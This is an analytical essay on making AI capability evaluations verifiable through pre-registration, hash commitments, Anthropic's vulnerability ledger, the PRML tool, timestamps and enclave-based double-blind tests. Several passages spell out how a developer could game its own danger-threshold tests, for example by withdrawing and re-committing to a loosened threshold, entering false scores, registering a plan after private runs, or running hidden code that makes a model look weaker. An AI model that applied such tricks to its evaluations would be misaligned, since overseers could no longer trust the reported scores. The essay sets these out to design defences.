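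Scientists in other fields handle changes of plan through pre-registration, or filing the plan before collecting the data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts this to AI evaluations. Under its protocol, the plan is "not carved in stone", but evaluators must document and justify every departure from it. Even careful work can involve many departures. Lu and his co-authors logged 147 timestamped amendments to their own registered audit and kept the predictions that failed.

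A developer can do the same with commitments. It leaves the original plan in place, commits to each amendment when it makes the change, and records in each one which results it had already seen. At release it opens the plan and all the amendments. Readers can then give an amendment made before the first run the same weight as the original plan, and treat one made after the grading as only an explanation.

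### What the file has to fix

A score binds the developer only if the committed file settles the following points before the first run. The details are examples of what the file could contain for the test of 200 tasks.

1. The model version, identified by a hash of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If training is still under way, the file gives a rule for choosing the version, such as the one that the developer will release.
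2. The tasks, with a hash of each of the 200, a note of which ones share a practice system, and the procedure for finding faulty ones.
3. The tools, including the harness, the reasoning setting, internet access, the model's access at the start, and the limits on time and tokens.
4. The attempts: five full runs with one attempt per task in each, all of which count.
5. The grading, meaning the program that checks the hidden strings, and the person outside the development team who decides disputed cases.
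6. The estimator, here the share of all 1,000 attempts that succeed, with an error calculated from the groups of related tasks. A forecast also needs its tolerance or scoring rule.
7. The rounding. The developer compares whole numbers and rounds only for display, so the model reaches the threshold at 200 successes out of 1,000.
8. The treatment of failed runs. The developer repeats an interrupted attempt up to twice and then counts it as solved, and it repeats the whole test if an error made the tasks harder.
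9. The verdict when the interval crosses the threshold. Under the cautious rule, the developer adds the safeguards unless the whole interval lies below 20%.

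## Anthropic's ledger of hashed vulnerability findings

Since April 2026, Anthropic has published commitments to thousands of files that describe vulnerabilities (security flaws in software), not test scores. It published the first on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities it found had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without them outsiders had very little to check the claim against.

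The team therefore published the SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents, each either a vulnerability report or a program that exploits a vulnerability. It promised to replace every hash with a link to the document no later than "90 plus 45 days" after reporting the vulnerability to the affected party. The numbers come from a software industry convention, which Anthropic explained in a May update. Whoever finds a vulnerability waits 90 days before publishing it or, if a patch comes out sooner, until about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

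### How the ledger works

On 22 May, Anthropic added a public ledger of hashes, this time using the 512-bit version of SHA-3. The ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Anthropic reveals more about each entry as disclosure advances.

| Stage | What readers can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet told the software's maintainers | The hash and a commitment date |
| Anthropic has sent the maintainers its report | Also the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings |
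| The disclosure window has closed | Also the finding's identifier, the project, the type of bug and the committed file |

Anthropic (2026) said its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by 2 November. It had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) found fewer fixes in the ledger itself, where 217 entries had the status "fixed" on the same day.

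Anthropic never removes a hash, which is one of the rules that a register of forecasts would need. But it can mark an entry as withdrawn, and if it does so before opening the entry, readers will only ever see the hash and the date. Readers also cannot tell why Anthropic withdrew an entry. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists several possible reasons: Anthropic retracted the finding, someone already knew about the bug, or Anthropic edited the file, which gives it a new hash and a new entry.

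This does little harm when the file describes a bug, but it would defeat the purpose of committing to a threshold. The developer with the 200 tasks could commit to 20%, see its model solve 43 tasks (21.5%), change the threshold in the file to 25%, commit to the edited file, mark the first entry as withdrawn and open only the second. A ledger of thresholds would therefore need a rule that developers open withdrawn entries too.

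*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, counted 419 withdrawn entries and about 1,650 duplicates in the November ledger. Anthropic had reported all but about 190 of the roughly 5,280 active entries that remained.

### Whether the hashes hide the findings

In an appendix to the April post, Carlini and colleagues rely on pre-image resistance to keep their documents secret, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given hash. This is enough only if nobody can guess the file's contents, and a rival could guess them if the file contained only a score.

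A vulnerability report is much harder to guess because an attacker would have to reproduce every character of the description. The April hashes therefore very probably hide their documents, even though the post mentions no nonce.

According to Anthropic, each file behind the ledger is a text file in a fixed format, with its fields in a set order and no extra spaces, so the same content always gives the same hash. The fields include the identifier, the project, the title, the location of the bug, the times when Anthropic discovered the bug and created the record, the severity ratings, a description, and steps to reproduce the bug. The file also contains a SHA-256 hash of the program that demonstrates the bug, so Anthropic can reveal the report without releasing the program. The listed fields do not include a nonce.

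The free text usually makes up for this. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if it did not know the content or chose not to commit to it, and a file with no description would be much easier to guess. The eight characters at the end of the identifier add about 40 bits of uncertainty if they are random, and a time recorded to the second adds about 16 if the attacker knows the day. Together, these fall well short of the 128 random bits that the IETF recommends. Anthropic could easily add a nonce of that length, which would make guessing impractical even for a file with no description.

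### Whether they bind Anthropic

Carlini and colleagues add that "for similar reasons" they could not later reveal a different document with the same hash. This is right, but it depends on collision resistance, because Anthropic wrote its files before publishing the hashes and could have tried to prepare two versions of each with the same hash, as the cryptographers did with their twelve election predictions. Both hash functions are strong enough, since a generic collision search would take about 2^112 computations for the April hashes and 2^256 for those in the ledger.

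The team concedes in a footnote that a commitment proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Readers can rule out an empty file, because without a nonce it always has the same SHA3-224 hash, beginning 6b4e0342, and none of the fifteen hashes begins that way. But they could not distinguish a file containing one space or a page of nonsense from a real report until Anthropic revealed its contents.

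### Where the dates come from

Anyone who saved the April post when it appeared can confirm that the fifteen documents existed by then. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence. In May, Anthropic stated in its *Disclosure ledger* that it published a hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. By November, it had added a note that the "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

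An entry can become public long after the date it carries. Garrity (2026), who follows the ledger for VulnCheck, reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic did not update it between 22 May and about the start of September. An entry dated in June therefore cannot have been public before about September. He also found that the date the ledger shows for opening a finding is not the day Anthropic opened it.

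The dates matter when two people find the same bug. Garrity counted 18 opened findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Suppose the patch for one of these came out on 1 July, the ledger gives 20 June as the commitment date, and the hash first appeared in the late-summer update. Anthropic may well have found the bug on its own in June, but it could also have written up the bug in July after reading the patch. The hash does not show which happened. If the hash had been in the May version of the ledger, the patch could not have been the source. An independent timestamp for each entry would have shown whether Anthropic committed to the finding before the patch came out.

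### What Anthropic has opened

Outsiders cannot work out most of the April deadlines, because the 135 days run from the date Anthropic reported each vulnerability and the post does not give those dates. If Anthropic had reported every vulnerability by 7 April, the last document would have been due on 20 August, but the company was still reporting some of them.

One of the fifteen has a firmer deadline because it concerns a flaw in a cryptography library that became public on the morning of the post, presumably after Anthropic had reported it. That document was due by 20 August at the latest. In late May, the post still showed all fifteen hashes, and there seems to be no public record of Anthropic publishing the document behind any of them since. A ledger page about the same flaw would not keep Anthropic's promise, because the ledger uses a different hash function on a different file. Anthropic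 has to publish the original April document.

Anthropic also worded the promise in two ways. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it would reveal the specifics "after a fix is in place", with no time limit, so the details of a bug that nobody fixes can stay secret forever. The technical post allows 135 days, whether or not a fix exists.

Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found in June that Anthropic had opened 27 findings and that ten others had passed the 90-day deadline unopened. Another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days. Garrity called those 30 days "the real test", and Anthropic then did not update the ledger until about September.

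On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some high- and critical-severity findings were past the deadline and still unpublished. It did not say how many, or whether any corresponded to the April hashes. It gave the maintainers 30 more days, until about mid-December, and said it would then publish the reports. For vulnerabilities it reports from January 2027, it will cut the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity and to 45 for the rest, partly because other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs.

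Anthropic may have had good reasons to be late. Maintainers are short of time, and publishing an unpatched flaw on schedule can hurt people who use the software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also describes the deadlines as targets and allows extensions. A developer that had committed to a danger threshold would rarely have such an excuse, because publishing a threshold such as "40 out of 200" would not endanger anyone.

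One person with a short script could check in an afternoon whether every opened finding matches its hash. Because Anthropic controls both the ledger and the published files, the check would ideally use a copy of the ledger that someone else saved before the findings were opened. Garrity's reviews cover counts, dates and severity, and no outsider seems to have published the result of a hash check, so readers have only Anthropic's word that the published files reproduce the hashes.

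### The dispute over "thousands"

Fifteen hashes were too few to support a claim about thousands of vulnerabilities, even if Anthropic had opened them all the next day. The claim rested on the model's own ratings and on 198 reports that security contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

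Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the 198 reviews "impressive, but incomplete" and said the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model had flagged sound code. Researchers had found that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent bugs in patched code.

I would add that the number of reviews was not the main weakness.

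With 198 reports, the 89% agreement rate on severity has a standard error of about two percentage points. But the sample was not random, because Anthropic sent the reviewers its most severe findings first, and agreement about severity does not show what share of all the findings were real.

Anthropic has since published much more evidence on both points. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The firms gave the same severity rating as Claude for 88.0% of 1,868 findings and were within one level for 97.9%, almost the same as in April.

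Claude rated 302 of those findings critical, but the firms agreed on only 170 (56%) and moved most of the others down to "high". With "high" and "critical" combined, the firms agreed with Claude 96% of the time. The April claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities has therefore held up well among the findings that firms have reviewed, but the estimate of over a thousand critical ones was probably too high.

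These firms work for Anthropic, and they count a bug as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers will not fix it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without a firm's review. Garrity found that, among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic says the ratings differ because many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not have access to when it rates a bug.

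VulnCheck's November review is the most critical. It contrasts 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. The curl reports came from a service that sends maintainers findings no human has reviewed, so they don't contradict the 94.2% figure, which covers only reviewed findings. The number of fixes depends as much on how busy maintainers are as on whether the bugs are real.

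Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which shows that the number of hashes overstated the number of distinct vulnerabilities by a wide margin. VulnCheck also treats the rise as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first, but the label does not cover that case.

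Some evidence of Mythos Preview's abilities does not depend on the ledger. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

### Possession by a date, not foresight

Anthropic already knew about each vulnerability when it hashed the report, so the ledger, unlike a pre-registration, contains no predictions that a later result could prove wrong. Each entry is like the developer committing to "43 out of 200" after the test.

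Proving possession of a report is still more useful when the report describes a vulnerability than when it gives a test score. Once Anthropic reveals a vulnerability report, anyone with the right version of the software can follow the steps and see whether the bug is there. A revealed file containing "43 out of 200" shows only that the developer wrote down that number.

Even a genuine bug does not show that a model found it without help or how many attempts it took. Readers have to trust Carlini and colleagues' report that about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and that the run that found the most serious bug cost under $50.

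Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the ledger either, because Anthropic hashes only the findings it has reported or plans to report. More than 30,000 of the 37,966 candidates therefore have no entry. Some are waiting for review and others will turn out to be wrong, but checking every hash in the ledger would not reveal how many.

Anthropic could use the same ledger to test how well it predicts the number of vulnerabilities a model will find. Before its next model searches a fixed list of projects, Anthropic could commit to the number it expects outside firms to confirm, along with the search budget and the counting rules.

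## PRML and other dated plans: showing that the threshold came first

Anthropic's ledger covers findings the company already had. A developer that wants credit for its threshold has to show that the threshold existed before anyone had a result, which is harder. Cüneyt Öztürk, a software developer working alone, designed PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) for this purpose in 2026. It is a file format for writing down what a test has to achieve, and it comes with a free program, falsify, that creates and checks the files.

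### From file to verdict

A PRML file, called a manifest, has nine required fields. They include the metric (what the test measures), a comparison such as "at least", the threshold, a hash of the dataset, and the random seed (a number that lets others repeat a program's random choices). Öztürk's worked example requires an accuracy of at least 0.85.

The program first rewrites the manifest as canonical bytes, a standard form that fixes the order of the fields, how numbers are written and how text is encoded, so that the same content always gives the same hash. The example is 316 bytes long in this form, and its SHA-256 hash begins 9cb2a71b. Such rules are hard to get right, and Öztürk had to issue a three-part correction to the specification on 15 November, even though he wrote the software in four programming languages and tests that all four produce identical bytes.

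The program then sends the manifest to a registry, which dates it by obtaining a timestamp under RFC 3161, an internet standard. A timestamp authority receives the hash, adds the time and signs both, without needing to see the file.

The registry also enters the hash in Rekor, a public log run by the open-source project Sigstore. Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left, which it signs. Anyone can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying the neighbouring hash at each level. The receipt in Öztürk's example is for entry 76,716,892, and in a log of about that size the proof takes 27 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. If the operator later altered the entry, the hashes would no longer produce the one it had signed.

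That receipt proves the manifest existed by 05:43:56 UTC on 23 August 2026, and readers can check the receipt offline. The program is designed for a timestamp and log entry that both come from Sigstore, so a reader who distrusts Sigstore would want a timestamp from another source.

After the run, the developer enters the measured value. The program prints PASS for 0.934 and FAIL for anything below 0.85. If someone has lowered the threshold in the file to 0.80, the file's hash changes to one starting with 77559d46 and the program prints TAMPERED, even though 0.934 passes under both thresholds. The program compares the file with a hash stored beside it, which the developer could replace by locking the edited file again. Outsiders should therefore check the file against the timestamped hash.

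For the test of 200 tasks, a pass would be a low score, such as "less than 0.20". If the model solves 43 tasks, the developer enters 0.215 and the program prints FAIL. If the developer deletes four solved tasks from the dataset, the dataset no longer matches its hash and the program reports an error. But the developer could leave the dataset unchanged, calculate the score without those four tasks (39/196), and enter 0.199. The program would print PASS, because it doesn't check that the entered value is the real result. The required fields also leave out much of a full test plan, including the number of attempts per task.

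### The sealed form

The registry normally publishes the whole manifest, which would reveal a threshold that a developer wants to keep secret. With the "sealed" option, it publishes only the hash and the timestamps. The program's documentation doesn't mention a nonce. Without one, a rival could guess the threshold and check the guess against the hash.

The manifest's identifier probably prevents this. The program generates it in a format with up to 74 random bits, which is too many for an ordinary rival to search but well short of the 128 that the IETF recommends. A developer loses this protection if it makes up its own identifier or mentions the real one in a public document.

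No outsider appears to have reviewed the sealed form. In September, Öztürk sought $6,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund, on a page titled *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*. He budgeted $1,500 to find out whether one sealed commitment can "open as different criteria object", a question about binding. SHA-256 itself is unlikely to be the weak point. The conversion to canonical bytes is a likelier one, since it might produce the same bytes from two manifests with different meanings. If he raised only $4,500, he would have the conversion and the registry reviewed and leave the sealed form for later. He also warns that agreement among his four versions is limited evidence, because one person wrote them all.

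Until someone does that review, a developer that wants secrecy would do better to hash its own file with a 256-bit nonce and send the hash directly to a timestamp authority.

### The missing link to the run

Öztürk wrote in an earlier Manifund funding request, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, that PRML "proves the bar was locked first." Posting as sk8ordie84 in *Model cards vs pre-registration*, he also listed proof that the threshold was set before the run among the advantages of a manifest.

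The falsify documentation is more careful. It correctly states that a receipt shows that the manifest existed no later than the timestamp, but not that the run came afterwards. The program prints this warning whenever it verifies a receipt.

Öztürk calls the missing piece "execution linkage", a standard way to tie the commitment to evidence from the run. At $13,000, it was the largest item in the $30,000 plan he put to donors on Manifund. The program has since gained commands called linkage start, finish and verify, but its main documentation does not explain what they prove. A record of when the run started would show little if the developer made it alone, because the developer could already have run the same test privately.

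falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes an add-on for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running tests. In its example, a model has to refuse at least 95% of 500 harmful requests. The add-on checks Inspect's log against the committed threshold, so the developer no longer types in the score. But the log is a file on the developer's own computer. The add-on also doesn't require anyone to publish every threshold they register, so readers would still need a numbered register to count them.

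The example hash in the add-on's instructions begins with e3b0c44298fc1c14, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. It is presumably a placeholder, but few readers would recognize it.

### How much demand there is

Öztürk's main evidence of need comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that use AI with firms that test it. By his account, the programme asks participants, in writing, to publish their pass thresholds. He read 29 published case studies and found only three that let a reader recover the rule separating good results from bad. Only one stated a number, the 80% mark that auditors of hiring software take from US employment guidelines.

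He made the count himself and has an interest in it being low, but he published his classification of each case so that others can dispute it. The organisers count one more case in total, with 17 in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* and 13 in its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. A bigger limitation is that these are tests of products such as hiring tools and career-guidance assistants. They show that testers often leave out their decision rules, but they don't show what frontier developers do with danger thresholds.

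*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published information about AI tests into one standard record, with a field for a link to a preregistration. The field was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks, which must mean none, because a single link would have rounded to 0.2%.

On Manifund, Öztürk cites this figure to conclude that hardly anyone has adopted a checkable way to preregister, but it is weak evidence for that. The system fills most of its fields automatically from existing records, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave decisions made before a run to separate preregistration systems. The zero shows that the records they collected contain no links to such plans. Some researchers have certainly filed plans that the records don't mention. Another finding by Reuel and colleagues is more relevant to the running example. For tests of AI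 agents, which include most realistic cyber tests, the evaluation plan and its limits were missing from every result.

Other documents besides PREP-Eval have called for plans made in advance. Öztürk cites a January 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, that compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. Öztürk also cites a paper on frontier auditing by Brundage and colleagues, which recommends preregistering test protocols before results are known.

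Very few people have taken up PRML itself. In May, Öztürk set a public target of three outside contributors in 14 days and got none. Two days before the deadline, he found that the registry's counter showed eight distinct producers of manifests when there were two. Several catalogues now list the format, but he avoids calling that adoption. By late August he had two conversations about paid pilots but no contract.

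He has also used PRML on a real test. On 11 October he timestamped six pass marks for an evaluation of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text. Eight of the 12 outcomes met the marks, and he published the four failures too.

Öztürk has set a deadline of 1 February 2027 for the project as a whole. He will stop active development if, by then, nobody requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, no paid engagement has closed and no testing framework has built the format in. The original deadline was 1 December 2026, and only adoption by a testing framework counted as success. The change made his own threshold easier to meet by allowing more time and more ways to succeed. He pointed this out in a correction on 29 August, and a developer who loosens a threshold should do the same.

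The best objection he reports came from an assurance firm, which said that its managed assessments already fix the criteria before testing. If the client and the tester each hold a signed copy of the plan, neither can change it unnoticed, so a public timestamp adds little for them. The objection is weaker when a frontier developer tests its own model, because no second party holds a copy.

### What a date is worth in practice

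Several AI studies from 2026 have dated plans, but the dates differ greatly in what they prove. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, registered its plan on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, before the paper appeared. The registration date proves that the plan came before publication, but not that it came before the analysis, when an author would be tempted to adjust it.

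*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives a SHA-256 hash of its plan and the time the plan was frozen, 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October. The paper acknowledges that only a private repository records that time. A reader with a copy of the plan can check it against the hash, but has to take the date on trust.

*ContextEcho* (2026), a test of whether a model's character drifts during long coding sessions, comes with 15 preregistration documents and a list of their hashes. For anonymous review, the authors replaced the line that named them in six of the documents, so those six copies no longer match their hashes. They say the originals do match, but a reviewer could confirm this only by seeing the originals, which include the names. A developer that expects to redact part of its test plan should therefore commit to each part separately.

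Lu and colleagues are unusually open about what they had done before they froze their plan on 3 October. For one experiment, they registered three training runs as already finished and ten as still to come, so readers can give the ten later runs more weight.

None of these dates comes from an outside source that recorded both the plan and the start of the work. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) comes closer. It measures how often language model training data still contains errors that the European Union, internet standards bodies and scientific journals have officially corrected. Before each step, Gracia wrote down the question, the method and a forecast, hashed the files, and had the hash timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain.

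Such a timestamp works by combining many people's hashes into a Merkle tree and putting the top hash in a Bitcoin transaction. The network adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes, so the proof arrives late and gives only an approximate time. The proof is strong because backdating a block would mean redoing the computation behind every block since.

For four of Gracia's steps, the block came before the first results. For the other three it came 5 to 22 minutes after them, and he says that only his own logs show that the plans came first. A delay of that length could occur if he submitted each plan, started work at once and got results before the next block or two, but also if he looked at the results and then wrote the plan. He could have removed the doubt by waiting for the block before he started.

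Even for the other four steps, the time of the first results comes from Gracia's logs. The blockchain shows that each plan existed by a certain time, but not that he ran the experiment after that time.

Many of Gracia's forecasts were wrong, which is better evidence that he didn't write his plans afterwards, because someone inventing forecasts after seeing the results would have made them more accurate. He predicted that models shown an original passage and its correction, without labels, would choose the correction at least 55% of the time, but they chose it 53.4% of the time. He also predicted that a model trained on legal text would prefer the erroneous versions at least 5 percentage points more often than the model it was built from, but it preferred them 1.6 points less often. However, Gracia adds that he already knew part of the answer when he set some of his forecasts, and that his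 preregistration "establishes traceability, not bold predictions".

The same reasoning applies to the developer, which needs to prove that the threshold came first mainly when the result is convenient. If it opens a commitment to a threshold of 20% and reports a score of 21.5%, nobody will suspect that it chose the threshold after seeing the score, because it would then have chosen a higher one.

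### Registering after the results are known

Psychologists call writing a plan to fit results already in hand PARKing, short for "preregistering after the results are known". A researcher runs the study, sees the results, registers a plan that predicts them, waits a plausible length of time and publishes, all with genuine timestamps.

This would take the developer about three days. On Monday it runs the 200 tasks in private and the model solves 43, or 21.5%. On Tuesday it commits to a threshold of 25% and gets a timestamp. On Wednesday it runs the test officially. If the model's true rate is 21.5%, the official score will fall below 25% about 87% of the time. If it doesn't, the developer can abandon that run as faulty and try again.

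Better records of Wednesday's official run would not reveal the earlier run on Monday. The developer could be required to include in its log a random number that a public service released on Wednesday morning, which would prove that it completed the log after that. An outside witness could also watch the whole run. These measures would establish that a run took place on Wednesday, but a developer has no general way to prove that it had not already run the same test in private.

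Medicine has more experience with dated plans than any other field. Since 2005, the leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. The requirement probably helps. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported on large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 had found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers were declaring their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not account for the whole drop.

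However, opening a commitment helps only if someone compares the opened plan with the published result. Ben Goldacre and his colleagues compared 67 clinical trials in five leading journals with their registered plans or protocols. In 58 of them, they found unexplained discrepancies serious enough to call for a correction, such as planned outcomes left out of the article or new ones added. The plans had been available to the journals' editors.

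A secret first run of a whole clinical trial is also close to impossible, because recruiting and treating patients takes months or years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and many staff. An AI developer can run 200 tasks overnight without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Using an event that outsiders can date

A timestamp can prove that a file came before an event if outsiders know when the event happened. Everyone knew that the 2008 election came after the cryptographers published their hash in November 2007. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft internet standard, gives a hypothetical case in which regulators ask an AI laboratory how they can know that it registered its model's weights before a safety evaluation became public. A Bitcoin timestamp can prove this because the evaluation's publication date is known, but it cannot prove that the laboratory had not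 already seen the results in private.

Outside testers can show that their plan came before their results by timestamping it before the model is released. Suppose a university group timestamps a complete test plan, including the tasks and the analysis code, and promises to run it on the next model a certain company releases. The group cannot have already tested a model it had no access to. The plan has to define "the next model", or the group could choose among several released on the same day. It should also state whether anyone in the group gets early access to models, as some outside testers do.

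Timestamping a threshold before a model's release doesn't prove that the threshold came before the test results, because the developer has had the model for weeks or months by then and could already have tested it. The commitment would have to predate the model, and outsiders seldom know when a company began training. The practical solution is to commit very early, for example by timestamping a 20% threshold today for every model the developer releases a year or more from now. If it normally takes less than a year to train and release a model, it probably doesn't have any of those models to test yet.

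A threshold is better suited to early commitment than a forecast or a list of tasks. A forecast made a year ahead will be poor, and the tasks may be too easy by the time the developer uses them. A threshold lasts longer because the amount of danger that justifies extra safeguards should not depend on which model the developer has. But a threshold of 20% means little without the test it refers to. If the developer later replaces the tasks, it would have to show that a score of 20% on the new ones indicates about as much danger as 20% on the old ones, ideally by publishing how several older models score on both.

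### Tasks chosen by later randomness

Public randomness can create a dated event on purpose. nocherry's draft *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification* relies on a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. An earlier nocherry draft describes a benchmark author with 500 test cases. The author commits to the hashes of all 500 and states the probability that each will be revealed. The beacon's next number then determines which cases the author has to publish. Nobody could have predicted that number, so the author cannot have arranged for only the good cases to be revealed.

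A developer could use this to let outsiders inspect part of a secret test. It would commit to its 200 tasks, use the beacon to pick about 20, and publish those while keeping the other 180 or so secret. If four of the 200 were faulty, readers would have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one of them. The developer should get only one draw, because otherwise it could commit again under new hashes until it got a flattering selection.

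The beacon does much less to show that the threshold came first. Suppose the developer commits to a threshold and a pool of 2,000 tasks, and the beacon then selects the 200 that count. The developer can privately run all 2,000 beforehand. If its model reliably solves 430 of them (21.5%), the developer knows that a random 200 will give a score below 25% about 88% of the time. This is no harder to exploit than the rerun on Wednesday. Generating new tasks from the random number would not help much if the developer has the generator, because it can generate similar tasks beforehand and test its model on them.

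### Outside evaluators who hold the tasks

An evaluator that writes its own tasks and keeps them secret can vouch that the threshold came before the result more credibly than the developer can. The developer commits to its file and gets a timestamp, then the evaluator runs the test and signs a statement of when it started. The developer cannot have seen the result before committing, because it never had the tasks. Readers have to trust that the evaluator did not share the tasks or early results, but the evaluator has less reason to cheat than the developer, at least if the developer isn't paying it.

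This works well for a forecast, which is meant to show how well the developer knows its model. It doesn't matter if the developer has already tested the model thoroughly on its own tasks. If it predicts a score of 18.7% on tasks it has never seen and the evaluator measures 18.5%, the developer has shown that it understands the model.

It works poorly for a threshold, because a developer can know roughly what its model can do without seeing the evaluator's tasks. If the model scored about 21% on the developer's own tests, the developer can still set the threshold at 25% the day before the evaluator arrives, and the model will probably stay under it if the evaluator's tasks are about as hard.

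A developer that already has its model can therefore still make a credible forecast, but it can no longer prove that it set a new threshold without knowing what the model could do. It can instead reuse an old threshold. If it opened its commitment to a 20% threshold when it released its previous model and now applies the same threshold to the same test, readers can see that it did not tailor the number to the new model. If it wants a different threshold, it can commit to one for later models.

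The evaluator usually sends its tasks to the model on the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The tasks are therefore secret for only one test, unless the evaluator can run the model somewhere that neither side can look.

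## Google DeepMind's double-blind test: tying a score to a computation

A developer can commit to a score of "39 out of 200" without running any tasks, and the commitment will still pass every check when it is opened. Ruling this out requires evidence that the score came from running a particular model on particular tasks. An outside evaluator could provide that evidence, but developers don't want to share their models and evaluators don't want to share their tasks.

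In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two tests in which outsiders evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

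Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

### How an enclave shows what it ran

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip uses its key to sign an attestation, a statement about which software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe how the evaluator and the developer can rely on this attestation.

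1. Measurement: as the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs the hashes. The attestation also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, so the evaluator can encrypt its prompts for that enclave alone.
2. Reproducible builds: a hash shows that the software is fixed but not what it does. If everyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same files, anyone can work out which hash to expect.
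3. Verification: each side sends the enclave a fresh random number, which has to appear in the attestation so that nobody can reuse an old one. Each side then compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends its data only if they all match.

Next, both sides upload their code, and the enclave runs it only after both have approved it. Either side may hide parts of its code that contain trade secrets. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power. In the basic design, only aggregate results leave the enclave.

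This protects the evaluator's prompts better than it protects the score. Hidden code that uses only permitted functions cannot leak a prompt, but it could still skip some of the model's layers and make the model look weaker than it is.

### What the pilot achieved

The AILuminate test used a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, in a Google Cloud machine protected by Intel's enclave technology, TDX. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

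The pilot was much more ambitious than an earlier trial of the same software. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute ran that trial in 2024 using only public material. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test set had five rows.

However, the attestation in the 2026 pilot did not cover a score, because AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff graded them outside the enclave. Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test. For the test of 200 cyber tasks, the grading program could run inside the enclave.

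The paper describes other gaps. Gemini's software contains proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to remove, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or check it against the agreed list. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. The pilot also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

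Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. In the pilot, the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested. A developer that wants to convince sceptics of a danger score should use another company's machines.

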